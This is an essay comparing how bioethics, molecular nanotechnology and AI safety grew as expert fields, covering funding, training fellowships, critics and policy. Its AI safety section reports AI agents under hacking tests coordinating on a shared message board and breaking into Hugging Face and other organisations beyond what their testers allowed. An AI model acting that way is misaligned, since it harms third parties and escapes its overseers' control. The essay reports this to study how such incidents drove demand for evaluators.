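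Other philosophers soon proposed alternatives. H. Tristram Engelhardt put liberty above doing good, while Edmund Pellegrino, a doctor who later directed the Kennedy Institute, put the patient's good first. K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert objected that people can't use an unranked list of principles to decide what to do when the principles conflict. Callahan came to regret how much individual autonomy dominated the field and argued for more attention to the common good, as Cook (2015) describes in *Looking back*. None of these approaches replaced the four principles in the standard textbooks.

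The criticism that the principles depended on who happened to take part is only partly fair. Before the retreat, the commission was already working with three provisional principles: avoid or minimise harm, treat people fairly, and obtain informed consent. These were so close to the final list that a different group would probably have produced something similar. Beauchamp and Childress also answered their critics over eight editions of their book and accepted some of the criticism.

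The critics have a stronger case about emphasis. In practice consent came before fairness in choosing subjects, because a researcher who fails to obtain consent can't begin, whereas an unfair choice of subjects rarely stops a study. A commission with more social scientists, or more members who had been patients or research subjects, might well have made fairness harder to ignore. Some of the commission's decisions also lasted longer than the people who wrote them wanted. In 2004 Beauchamp was still objecting to the rules on research in prisons, which he had disliked from the start.

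### A fixed share of the genome budget

Foundations lost interest in bioethics, much as they did in nuclear weapons. Callahan wrote in 1999 that none of the large foundations that had supported the Hastings Center regularly made bioethics grants after the 1980s. The main new source of money was the Human Genome Project, an international effort to read the complete sequence of human DNA.

James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, ran the NIH's part of the project. During the debate over Mondale's proposals, he was among the scientists who wanted the public involved in decisions about new biology. In 1988 he announced that some of the genome budget would go to ethics, and the programme began in 1990. The NIH set aside 3% at first and later 5%, which Congress made a legal minimum in 1993. The Department of Energy, the other American funder, set aside about 3%. The United States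 spent roughly $2.7 billion on the whole project, so the ethics share was probably somewhere between $80 million and $135 million. Even after adjusting for inflation, that is more than Muehlhauser's estimate for the field's first decade.

The programme, known as ELSI (ethical, legal and social implications), had a guaranteed budget and recruited experts ahead of demand, when few genetic tests were in use. It paid for research on the privacy of genetic information, how clinics should introduce new tests, and how well patients understood the results. Some early grants funded studies that tested ways of offering screening for the gene that causes cystic fibrosis. The programme also supported a task force that reported in 1997 on the safety and accuracy of genetic tests.

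The programme's best claim to have influenced policy is the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which stops American health insurers and employers from using genetic information against people. In 1995 its advisers and a breast cancer group held a workshop that recommended such limits on insurers, and Representative Louise Slaughter introduced a bill the same year. In 1996 Virginia Lapham and colleagues published a survey of 332 people from support groups for genetic conditions, in which 22% said they or a relative had been refused health insurance because of the condition. The respondents were not a random sample and nobody checked their accounts, but members of Congress had little other evidence.

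The bill then took thirteen years to pass. The Senate approved versions unanimously in 2003 and 2005, but employers' groups opposed them and Republican leaders in the House did not bring them to a vote. Democrats won the House in the 2006 elections, and Slaughter became chair of the committee that controls its agenda. In 2008 the House passed the final bill by 414 votes to 1. The act does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance. The research helped to define the problem and draft the remedy, and the election made passage possible. Patient groups had lobbied for the law throughout, and many states already had similar laws, so Congress might have acted without the programme.

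Critics charged that the money made the people who should have been questioning the project less willing to do so. Researchers who depended on a genome agency for grants had more reason to ask how society should handle genetic information than whether the project was worth its cost. In 1992 a House committee complained that the programme had no effective way of turning its research into policy and called for an independent advisory body. The lawyer Lori Andrews resigned as head of the programme's advisory group in 1996 after disputes over its independence. She later wrote that Watson had told her he wanted a group that would talk endlessly and achieve nothing. Watson enjoyed shocking people, so the remark may not reflect his real motives.

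Defenders reply that outside reviewers judged the grant applications, that researchers could publish whatever they found, and that hardly anyone else was offering to fund the research. The programme also gave critics of genetics a platform. The sociologist Troy Duster, who had warned in a 1990 book that genetic screening could revive eugenics, later led the advisory group.

These replies deal fairly well with the suspicion that officials censored anyone, but they don't show that the programme could have resisted the scientists who paid for it. The 2008 law is poor evidence that it could, because geneticists wanted the law too. People who feared losing their insurance were refusing genetic tests and staying out of studies, and Francis Collins, Watson's successor, lobbied for the law for years.

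## Molecular nanotechnology: a community its neighbours shut out

Bioethicists became the recognised experts on medical ethics partly because organised medicine had dropped the subject, but Eric Drexler, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), chose a subject that chemists thought was already theirs. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation* he proposed an "assembler", a machine much smaller than a living cell that would hold reactive molecules and press them together in exactly the right place. By repeating this, it could build almost any stable structure, including a copy of itself. Drexler called the idea nanotechnology, after the nanometre, a billionth of a metre. People now usually call it molecular nanotechnology or molecular manufacturing, because chemists and materials scientists use the shorter name for much of their own work.

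Assemblers would have to copy themselves to be practical. A single assembler that placed a billion atoms a second would take 19 million years to make 12 grams of diamond. If every assembler copied itself every 1,000 seconds, one would become 69 billion in ten hours, and together they could make the diamond in under another two and a half hours.

The same doubling could be dangerous. Drexler warned that assemblers able to feed on ordinary matter might escape and multiply until they reduced the living world to "grey goo". In his example, the copies would outweigh the earth in less than two days if they never ran out of raw material.

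Drexler assumed that somebody would eventually develop assemblers, and he wanted people to work out safeguards first. In 1986 he and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in California to prepare society for both the benefits and the risks. Supported by private donors, the institute held conferences from 1989 and gave research prizes from 1993. In 2000 it published safety guidelines, which said that nobody should build replicators able to multiply in the natural environment, though nobody has yet been able to build one.

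### Popular books before experiments

Drexler published a short theoretical paper in a leading scientific journal in 1981, but most people first met his ideas in *Engines of Creation*, a book for general readers. A second popular book followed in 1991. *Nanosystems*, which grew out of his MIT doctorate, set out the full technical case in 1992. It contains designs and calculations but no experiments, because nobody had the tools to build the machines. Drexler compared such work to studies of spaceflight before Sputnik. Engineers are used to analysing machines that don't exist yet, but chemists want to see a reaction work, because many that look plausible on paper fail in the lab. Foresight also attracted more programmers and engineers than chemists. Ralph Merkle, one of its leading researchers, was already known for his work in cryptography.

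Politicians liked the idea more than chemists did. President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000. The New Atlantis, a journal sympathetic to Drexler, reported in 2004 that when lawmakers discussed the field's industrial potential, they were thinking of molecular manufacturing, not stain-resistant trousers. Drexler had helped to create demand for nanotechnology, but established researchers who worked on very small structures of any kind were better placed to meet it, and they received most of the money. In *Exploring Nanotechnology's Origins, Institutions, and Communities* (2016), McCray, Mody and colleagues trace much of this research to the microelectronics laboratories of earlier decades. They found that it produced very little knowledge that chemistry, materials science and electrical engineering wouldn't have produced anyway.

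They also had a reason to keep him at a distance. In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* about self-replicating machines and other technologies that he feared could destroy humanity. Two years later Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* featured a swarm of nanomachines that killed people. Researchers who had just won a large federal programme did not want the public to associate it with such dangers.

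### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The best-known and most damaging critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University in Texas who had shared a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering hollow carbon molecules. He had campaigned for years for a national nanotechnology programme, and he said that reading Drexler's *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had got him started in the field.

In a 2001 article in *Scientific American*, Smalley argued that assemblers were impossible. To control a reaction, an assembler would need many tiny fingers to steer every atom near the reaction site. The fingers would themselves be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that had bonded to a finger might not come off.

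Drexler replied in an open letter that he had never proposed any such fingers. *Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003), an article in the American Chemical Society's magazine *Chemical & Engineering News*, introduced this letter and three more from the two men's debate. Drexler pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes, which carry out reactions and build proteins in cells, position molecules without fingers. Smalley agreed that enzymes do precise chemistry, but said that they work only in water and that nothing that works in water can make steel, silicon or most of the other materials modern technology depends on. He asked what chemistry could do the same job without water.

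Drexler answered that he had a factory in mind, not an artificial cell. In a flask, molecules collide at random, so a chemist depends on some sites being more reactive than others. In Drexler's factory, tiny conveyors and arms would bring the molecules together at a chosen site and keep them away from everything they shouldn't touch. He claimed this would allow around a million steps a second, with the reliability of switches in a computer. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one. All the atoms involved have to move along a particular path, and a simple arm can't control that. He expected very few reactions to work this way.

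Drexler's proposal depends on each step being highly reliable because errors accumulate. If a part takes 1,000 steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, about one part in 23,000 comes out perfect. Raising the success rate of each step to 99.999% makes 99% of parts perfect.

The Foresight Institute later claimed that Smalley had conceded the point about enzymes. He had conceded that they work, which no chemist doubts, but he still denied that they could build what Drexler wanted. Drexler was right that Smalley's objection about fingers did not apply to his designs. On the rest, Smalley had the stronger practical case, because Drexler offered calculations rather than the list of working reactions a chemist would have wanted. But Smalley showed only that the assembler was unproven, not that it was impossible, because he couldn't rule out that such reactions exist.

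Smalley's last letter to Drexler suggests that he objected to more than the chemistry. He had recently spoken to about 700 school pupils, and many of those who wrote essays for him were worried about self-replicating robots. He told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children."

### Left out of the 2003 act

The magazine printed the exchange on 1 December 2003. Two days later President Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which authorised about $3.7 billion over four years. The act gave a basis in law to the National Nanotechnology Initiative, Clinton's programme, which Muehlhauser mistakenly credits Bush with creating that year.

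An earlier version of the bill had called for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. The final act called instead for a study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves without a machine to position them. Chemists had been doing this for decades. Mark Modzelewski, who ran a trade association for nanotechnology companies, had dismissed Drexler's ideas as fantasies, and the companies had products to sell that did not need assemblers. KurzweilAI's *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly* (2003), from another site friendly to Drexler, said national policy "excludes molecular assembly". The law gave agencies no reason to fund work on molecular manufacturing, though it did not forbid anyone to do so.

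Drexler had asked for an independent scientific review in both of his letters, and he eventually got something close to one. A National Research Council committee carried out the study of self-assembly and chose to consider his proposals too. It concluded in 2006 that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast or accurate such factories might be, and recommended funding experiments to test the theory. This was more favourable to Drexler than Smalley had been, but no large programme followed.

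### Cryonics, and how much tactics mattered

Muehlhauser suggests that the advocates of molecular nanotechnology made enemies unnecessarily. They sought a mass audience before doing much technical work, and they were dismissive of the scientists they most needed to recruit. Chemists resented that untested ideas got more attention than their own results, and some wrongly suspected that the publicity was bringing in large sums of money. The chemists responded by keeping the newcomers out.

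Muehlhauser saw the same pattern in cryonics, which also began with a popular book in the 1960s. Its neighbours were cryobiologists, who study how cold affects living tissue. According to Mike Darwin, a cryonicist, they called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue. The cryobiologists rewrote their professional society's bylaws to block new members who practised cryonics, and passed over existing members for promotion if they had links to it. They also threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, so the cryonicists had to build their own. By the time Muehlhauser wrote, companies had frozen only about 250 people in half a century.

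The nanotechnology and cryonics cases overlap. *Engines of Creation* has a chapter on preserving people until future machines can repair them, and Merkle became a director of Alcor, one of the main cryonics organisations. Some of the same people may therefore have made the same mistakes in both cases, and the link with cryonics probably hurt Drexler's standing among chemists.

Muehlhauser is very unsure that any of this made a difference. Both fields may have stayed small because their central claims are doubtful. For nanotechnology, some evidence supports his doubt. Japan, China and several European countries also spent heavily on nanotechnology in the 2000s, and none of them built an assembler, even though Drexler had no feud with the officials in charge. But these countries had largely copied the American idea of what the field was, so they aren't an independent test. Zyvex is a better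 one. The software entrepreneur James Von Ehr founded the company in Texas in 1997, with his own money, to build the first assembler. It had no need to please Smalley, but it ended up making other products.

The main obstacle was probably the difficulty of building assemblers. With better manners, Drexler might have won a few experimental grants and some chemists as collaborators. That could have been useful even if assemblers are impossible, because researchers would have found that out sooner.

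### How far chemists have got

Researchers can now do several of the things Drexler's machines would need to do, although only slowly or on a very small scale. In 1989 IBM physicists spelled the company's name with 35 xenon atoms, using a scanning tunnelling microscope, which can sense and move single atoms with a fine tip. In 2003 a Japanese group used the tip of a similar instrument to pull one silicon atom out of a surface and put another in its place by mechanical force alone. In 2013 David Leigh's group in Manchester built a molecule that moves along a track and joins amino acids in a set order, though each one takes hours. Zyvex's successor company sells a machine that draws lines less than a nanometre wide on silicon.

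Work with biological materials has gone further. In 2006 Paul Rothemund of Caltech folded a long strand of DNA into shapes such as a smiley face, using shorter strands to hold it in place. McCray and colleagues describe how this method, called DNA origami, produced hundreds of millions of structures at a time and brought what had been a craft closer to industrial production. Other researchers can now design proteins that don't exist in nature. Nearly all of this happens in water, as Smalley said it would have to. But Drexler had suggested in 2003 that engineers start with water-based molecular machines and use them to build better ones, so he too can claim some of this progress.

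Nobody has publicly demonstrated a machine that builds a copy of itself from simple molecules, or a factory of the kind Drexler described, so the danger Foresight prepared for has not appeared. Drexler no longer thinks a grey goo accident is likely. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued in a technical journal that a nanofactory would not need free-roaming replicators, and that building such replicators would be difficult and pointless. They worried more about governments using nanofactories to make weapons. Drexler said he wished he had never used the term "grey goo". He later worked at Oxford on the safety of advanced AI.

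Other people kept believing the warning about self-replicating nanomachines. In August 2011 a parcel bomb injured two professors at a technical university near Mexico City. The extremist group that claimed responsibility cited such machines among its reasons for attacking nanotechnology researchers.

### Experts on nanotechnology and society

The 2003 act that left out Drexler's machines also created demand for people who could study the social effects of nanotechnology. It required the government to fund research on ethical, legal and environmental questions and to find out what the public thought. Officials had watched Europeans turn against genetically modified food in the late 1990s and didn't want the same reaction to nanotechnology, and they had the genome ethics programme as a model.

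In 2005 the National Science Foundation (NSF) chose two universities to run national centres on nanotechnology's effects on society. According to Physics Today's *NSF centers to study societal impact of nanotechnology*, Arizona State University received $6.2 million over five years and the University of California, Santa Barbara, $5 million. Flinn Foundation's *NSF renews Centers for Nanotechnology in Society* (2010) records renewals of about $6.5 million and $6.1 million. The four awards total nearly $24 million, about 0.1% of what the government spent on nanotechnology between 2001 and 2016. The Human Genome Project had given ethics a far larger share of its budget.

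The Arizona centre placed social scientists in laboratories so that researchers would think about the consequences of their work while they could still change it. It also held public discussions and ran a winter school. The Santa Barbara centre studied the history of the field, the global industry and people's views of the risks. Its researchers had expected the public to worry about medical accidents. UC Santa Barbara's *A Distinguished Record of Accomplishment* reports that people cared more about who would benefit and who would be harmed. The centre also found that companies making nanomaterials considered them fairly risky but strongly disliked regulation. It advised that the government probably needed to act at once to protect the companies' workers.

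Both centres did well by academic standards. Santa Barbara produced nearly 400 publications and trained about 200 people, from undergraduates to postdocs, at a cost of roughly $55,000 per trainee, including all the research. Youtie, Shapira and colleagues (2019), in *Research Network Emergence*, found that the Arizona centre produced more than a tenth of the papers on the social side of nanotechnology and received 14% of the citations. They did the study as part of the centre's own assessment and did not exclude self-citations.

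Research on toxicity was a separate and much larger effort. Federal agencies spent roughly $900 million studying nanotechnology's health and environmental effects between 2005 and 2016. In 2008 the NSF and the Environmental Protection Agency set up two centres for this work, at the University of California, Los Angeles, and at Duke University, with $38 million between them. The *Annual Report NSF Center for Nanotechnology in Society at University of California* (Harthorn, 2012) lists the Santa Barbara centre as a partner of the one in Los Angeles.

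Toxicologists found some real hazards. In 2008 researchers in Edinburgh injected carbon nanotubes into the abdomens of mice, and found that long, straight ones caused the same kind of damage as asbestos, while short or tangled ones did not. In 2013 the American government's workplace safety institute recommended a very low limit of one microgram per cubic metre for nanotubes in air. A year later the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified one type as possibly carcinogenic. In 2022 the European Union banned titanium dioxide, a white colouring that contains nanoparticles, from food because its experts could no longer rule out damage to DNA.

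### What became of the staff

NSF funding for both social science centres ended in 2016. Neither had an endowment like those that kept the arms control centres open, and the Santa Barbara centre closed that summer. Most of its people had somewhere to go. The professors held posts in anthropology, sociology and history, and the graduate students had earned degrees in their own subjects. The director, Barbara Herr Harthorn, became an associate dean, according to UC Santa Barbara. The university lists former trainees at MIT, Stanford, government agencies and companies, though it chose successful ones to list. David Guston, who ran the Arizona centre, became the first head of a new school there for studying innovation and society.

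They also broadened the subject. The scholarly society that the two centres helped found dropped "nanoscience" from its name and now covers new technologies in general. The Santa Barbara centre was studying fracking before it closed.

Students on practical courses may have done worse. From the mid-1990s, American colleges trained technicians for an expected boom in nanotechnology manufacturing, but McCray and colleagues report that far fewer of those jobs exist than forecasters projected. As with the physicists and the cybersecurity scholars, the mistaken forecast hurt the people who relied on it.

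### Did the centres prevent a controversy?

Nanotechnology never provoked a backlash like the European one against genetically modified crops. Radetz, Reinsborough and colleagues argue in *An assessment of engaged social science research in nanoscale science* that the Arizona centre made scientists more responsive to public concerns. If they are right, the centre may be partly responsible for the lack of a backlash. Guston is one of the co-authors. They wrote about changes among researchers, which are easier to observe than the prevention of a controversy.

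The two centres are unlikely to have done much to reassure the public, because few people were paying attention to nanotechnology. In a 2009 survey, about two-thirds of Americans said they had heard little or nothing about it, and the centres' public events reached only a few thousand people.

Events in Europe suggest the same thing. In 2006 about 100 Germans had breathing problems after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano. It looked like the feared trigger event, but interest faded once scientists found no nanoparticles in the product. The French government organised a national debate in 2009 and 2010 to let people air their concerns, but protesters disrupted the meetings so badly that the organisers cancelled some of them. Consulting the public early evidently doesn't guarantee calm, and may sometimes give opponents a public platform.

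Some of the sharpest criticism came from McCray and his co-authors, who worked at or with the Santa Barbara centre. They complained that many scholars of nanotechnology's ethics were preparing for futures that would probably never arrive. Hardly any of these scholars studied the semiconductor industry, which had been making things at the nanoscale for over a decade.

The centres' trainees took a general skill into other subjects, which is a better defence of the centres than their low cost. Defenders can still argue that if a backlash would have wiped out the value of the $24 billion the government had spent, the centres needed to lower its probability by only a tenth of a percentage point to pay for themselves. But almost any small programme passes this test, even one that has no effect.

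The toxicologists have a stronger case, because they found hazards in materials that people were already making and handling. Asbestos usually takes 20 to 50 years to cause cancer. If nanotubes act the same way, no one will be able to tell whether the exposure limit protected workers until the 2030s or later.

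## AI safety: a field whose demand is now arriving

AI safety is research and policy work meant to stop AI systems from doing serious harm, either by acting against their makers' intentions or by helping someone attack others. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford institute where Drexler later worked, was one of the first places to pay people to study the danger from advanced AI. The field's founders began recruiting when the best AI programs could barely hold a conversation, and for about twenty years few officials or companies wanted their advice. Between July and September 2026, AI companies, state governments and the White House all called for outside experts to check the most powerful systems.

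### From two small institutes to a funded field

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer aged 20, founded the organisation that became MIRI. At first he wanted to build a superhuman AI as quickly as possible, but within a few years he decided that it would probably be disastrous unless somebody first worked out how to control its aims. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Both organisations were tiny. Yudkowsky found many of his recruits online, through his essays on reasoning and his very long Harry Potter fan fiction.

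Larger donors arrived after Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Elon Musk gave $10 million for research grants in January 2015, and Coefficient Giving soon became the main funder. (Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote Coefficient Giving's study of young fields, had previously run MIRI.) The field grew faster after about 2020, when researchers had large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to experiment on. Oxford closed Bostrom's institute in 2024 after a long dispute over its administration, but by then the field no longer depended on it.

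Organised training came late. MATS, now the best-known fellowship, pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for about three months. It started in late 2021 as a side project of some Stanford students. In 2023, the Coefficient Giving team that funds such programmes surveyed 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Asked what had most influenced their careers, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the team funded, according to results published by team member Asya Bergal. A quarter named a university group, 20% named the careers charity 80,000 Hours, and 11% named Yudkowsky's writing.

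The team surveyed people who had mostly stayed in the field, and did so to evaluate its own grants, so the figures can't show how many would have come anyway. They are better evidence of where the field recruited. Many of the university groups, and the conferences that 12% named, were part of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, and the field's ties to it later became a political problem.

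### How many people and how much money

Stephen McAleese has made the most detailed count of people working on AI safety. In 2022 he estimated that about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 100 on policy and other non-technical work. By September 2025 his estimates were 600 and 500, or about 1,100 in all. He searched for organisations with the help of an AI research tool, visited their websites, and guessed how many of their staff worked on safety. His lists contain 70 technical organisations, two of which had closed, and 45 non-technical ones.

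The total is less precise than it looks. One technical group appears twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. McAleese put a Berkeley centre at 10 people, but one of its members said the true number was about 18. He put a Cambridge centre at 25, but a researcher there thought only about a quarter of its work was relevant. He also missed many Chinese groups, as well as people who work on safety at organisations that don't use that label.

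The growth in policy work is especially doubtful. Of the 489 people on McAleese's non-technical list, 294 worked at organisations that already existed in 2022, when he counted only 100 people. Some of these organisations had grown, but he had probably missed others in his first count. The technical figures are more comparable and suggest growth of about 21% a year. At that rate there would be about 750 technical staff in 2026, though nobody seems to have published a full count. Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which was an exaggeration unless she meant only the AI companies.

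Bergal's team gave more than $150 million in 2025, mostly for work connected with AI. That is about four and a half times what Ford's board set aside for arms control centres in 1973, after adjusting for inflation. The team's grants were only part of the philanthropic money. Between 30 and 60 grantmakers worldwide give hundreds of millions of dollars a year for AI safety, and well over half of that probably comes from Coefficient Giving.

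### What the training programmes publish

MATS, which is unusually open about its admissions, reports in *How many applicants made it to each stage?* that 2,203 people applied for the summer of 2026 and 126 (5.7%) received offers. A language model screened out the weakest applications and helped score the rest, and mentors then chose from those that remained. Applicants could select several tracks, so the rows below overlap.

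| Track | Applicants | Offers | Share offered a place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical research | 1,683 | 107 | 6.4% |
| Theory | 687 | 36 | 5.2% |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 17 | 3.8% |
| Technical governance | 373 | 20 | 5.4% |
| Computing infrastructure | 277 | 6 | 2.2% |

The AI companies now run programmes too. Anthropic has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025 and says that over 65% have published work from their fellowship. OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot fellowship that runs from September 2026 to February 2027. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people in total should finish research fellowships in 2026, although many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

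According to MATS, 80% of its alumni who finished before 2025 now work on AI safety or security, and 10% helped to found organisations in the field. A separate check of about 650 alumni of nine fellowships also found that around 80% were still in AI safety, but it was done quickly and without a formal definition of a safety job. Both 80% figures include people employed by the AI companies.

Alumni also told MATS how the programme had helped them: 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional contacts and 21 a reference from their mentor. The survey was voluntary and probably attracted the more successful alumni. Even so, credentials and contacts together were mentioned more than twice as often as skills, so fellowships partly serve to vouch for people who were already able.

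None of this shows what the fellows would have done without MATS. The programme could find out fairly cheaply by comparing the careers of the 63 people it put on its waiting list in summer 2026 with those of the fellows who only just got in.

### Too many beginners, too few people to lead them

Some people complain that the field trains far more junior researchers than it can employ, and a rough calculation supports them. McAleese's totals imply that the field grew 40% a year between 2022 and 2025. At that rate, it would add about 440 posts in a year, while at least 2,000 people finished fellowships. That is four or five fellows for each new post, not counting applicants who never did a fellowship.

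The true ratio is probably lower, because some fellows return to a degree, about one in ten goes on to another fellowship, and universities and companies that McAleese didn't list also hire people. But the 80% figure describes people who trained before 2025, when they had fewer competitors, and recent fellows will probably do worse. A fellowship takes months, so fellows soon learn whether they can find work, and the long swings of the cobweb model are less of a danger here than in physics.

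Employers, by contrast, complain of a shortage of experienced people. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who said they had too few senior researchers to supervise beginners, so they hired people who needed hardly any supervision. They also lacked research managers and, for policy work, people who had worked in government and knew how it makes decisions. Experienced heads of operations are scarce too.

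Both complaints can be true, and fast growth helps explain why. Suppose a researcher needs five years to become senior, nobody leaves and nobody senior joins from outside. In a field that grows by 10% a year, about 62% of the staff are senior. At 40% a year, only about 19% are. More fellowships for beginners reduce the senior share further.

The obvious remedy for the shortage is to hire experienced people from other fields, but employers' own hiring practices are part of the problem. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven leaders and recruiters already in it. It describes one post that drew 670 applications, while others stayed empty for months. One senior applicant went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. Five of the leaders and recruiters described questions that tested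 whether candidates knew the community, such as which events they had attended.

The applicants mostly came forward after reading an earlier article on the subject, so they may be more frustrated than most. Employers also had some reason for caution, since one organisation found that people with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in trial work. But another leader said every round produced at least 20 candidates who seemed ready to advance at once. If that is typical, the field is short of senior people whom employers already know, and employers could partly fix this by trusting strangers sooner.

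### Did the safety community speed up AI?

Some critics, including people inside the field, say AI safety helped create the danger it warned about. They have more evidence than Szilard's critics, because his prewar warnings attracted hardly any money.

Three of the leading AI companies have roots in the safety community. Shane Legg had worried about superhuman AI for years before he founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010. He and Hassabis met their first major investor, Peter Thiel, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute organised. Musk helped start OpenAI in 2015 because he feared Google, which had bought DeepMind, would control the technology. Coefficient Giving gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Former OpenAI staff who wanted more attention to safety founded Anthropic in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, one of the largest donors to safety research, led its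 first funding round.

In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up the arrival of human-level AI. Altman was teasing a critic, so the remark needn't be taken literally, but he also said that Yudkowsky had got many people at OpenAI interested in the subject.

Safety researchers also contributed methods. In 2017 a group from OpenAI and DeepMind, who wanted AI to follow intentions that are hard to write down, published a way to train a system on human judgements. People compare two of its outputs, and the training rewards whatever they tend to prefer. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small language model trained this way to those of a model more than 100 times larger that was not. The same method made ChatGPT pleasant enough to use that it attracted millions of people within days.

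Defenders reply that the main ingredients of modern language models came from outside the field. Google researchers with no particular interest in catastrophic risk invented the transformer, the design behind these models, and companies that made graphics chips for video games supplied the computing power. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training method, has argued that others would soon have found something like it, and that without it the world would have underestimated what these models could do.

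Few graduates of the field's programmes work directly on making AI more powerful. In the check of about 650 fellowship alumni, roughly 30, or 4.5%, worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. This is only partly reassuring, because work on a safety team can also make a product easier to sell.

The critics are probably right about timing. Google had built a capable chatbot before ChatGPT appeared but had not released it, and OpenAI's success pushed Google and others to move faster. If people worried about AI had not started or funded OpenAI, the race to build large language models might have begun months or a few years later, though it is hard to argue that it would never have begun.

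### What safety staff changed inside the companies

The usual reply is that somebody would have built these systems anyway, and that it is better to have safety researchers involved. Those researchers did change some practices. In early 2023 OpenAI let a small outside team (now METR, a nonprofit evaluator) test GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before its release. Later that year Anthropic published a policy that tied stricter safeguards to the results of such tests, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within nine months.

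The promises that safety staff drafted for AI companies became more useful than sceptics expected. In July 2026, Illinois passed a law that requires audits of AI companies against their own safety promises (Irwin, 2026, *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*), and without these documents there would have been much less to audit.

But safety staff have often lost when the stakes were high. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which included two people with links to the safety community, dismissed Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. OpenAI had also promised a team working on how to control superhuman AI a fifth of the computing power the company had secured, but dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it.

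Internal records could settle part of this dispute. To assess the effect on speed, researchers would need to know whether Google and others were already planning very large language models before OpenAI showed that they worked. The best evidence of influence would be releases that a company delayed because its safety staff objected, even though the delay hurt the company. Giving the same tests to companies with large and small safety teams would also help. The companies hold most of these records and have little reason to publish the embarrassing ones. Even with all the records, people would disagree about how much extra speed a given safeguard is worth.

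### The summer that created demand

On 11–13 July 2026, while being tested on their hacking ability, a group of OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged messages on a shared board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

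This was the trigger event, 26 years after Yudkowsky founded his institute and less than five years after MATS began. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company. Altman quickly endorsed the idea. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) notes that the evaluators had been in a fairly quiet part of the industry only two months earlier.

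The idea of outside audits was older than the attacks. California's legislature had considered it in 2024, and New York dropped it from a bill a year later. By the autumn of 2026 there were several versions:

| Where | What it involves | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Audits of whether companies keep their own safety promises | Law; audits from 2028 |
| California | Standards for auditing organisations, and a registry of evaluators | Two laws, signed in September |
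| Massachusetts | Yearly audits, and independent tests for catastrophic risk about every four months | Bill still in the legislature |
| Congress | Audits of whether the largest companies' safeguards are good enough | Bill unlikely to pass before the next Congress |
| White House | Six companies promise to work with an outside auditor or evaluator | Voluntary document, 29 September |

California's governor also asked a group of experts whether the state should require companies to have evaluators on site, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

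The field had evaluators and a policy proposal ready, but its testing methods were weaker. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, said it was very hard to ensure that people could infer much from the results beyond the test conditions. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that tests become less accurate as systems become more complicated, and called the situation "a mess".

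The demand could also fade. *Notes from the other existential risk*, by a climate campaigner, compares the Hugging Face attack to the floods and heatwaves that shocked people for a few weeks and changed little. The Illinois and California laws make that less likely in this case, but most of the companies' promises are voluntary.

### Are there enough evaluators?

Irwin reports that too few people have the right skills for a system as demanding as the Massachusetts one. The size of the shortage depends on what the auditors would have to do, and nobody has published a proper estimate. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, the three evaluators CNBC names, had about 65 staff in total in McAleese's 2025 count, including those who do no testing.

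Suppose each of the six companies that signed the White House document hosts six evaluators, which takes 36 people. The workloads in this example are invented. If each company also has three tests for catastrophic risk a year, and each test takes five people three months, that adds the equivalent of about 22 people working all year. Yearly audits by teams of four, also lasting three months, add six more. The total is about 65, which would occupy everyone at the three organisations and leave nobody to improve the tests. More than 200 researchers and evaluators have signed a letter that recommends giving several evaluation groups access to each company, and having two groups at each would double the total to about 130.

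The three organisations have probably grown since 2025, and McAleese's lists included about 75 people at the British government's AI Security Institute. So the shortage is dozens or perhaps a few hundred people, which is small compared with 2,000 new fellows a year. But a company's engineers could easily mislead somebody three months out of a fellowship. The work needs people who know how these systems are built and can tell a powerful company that it is wrong, and the field was already short of them before the laws passed.

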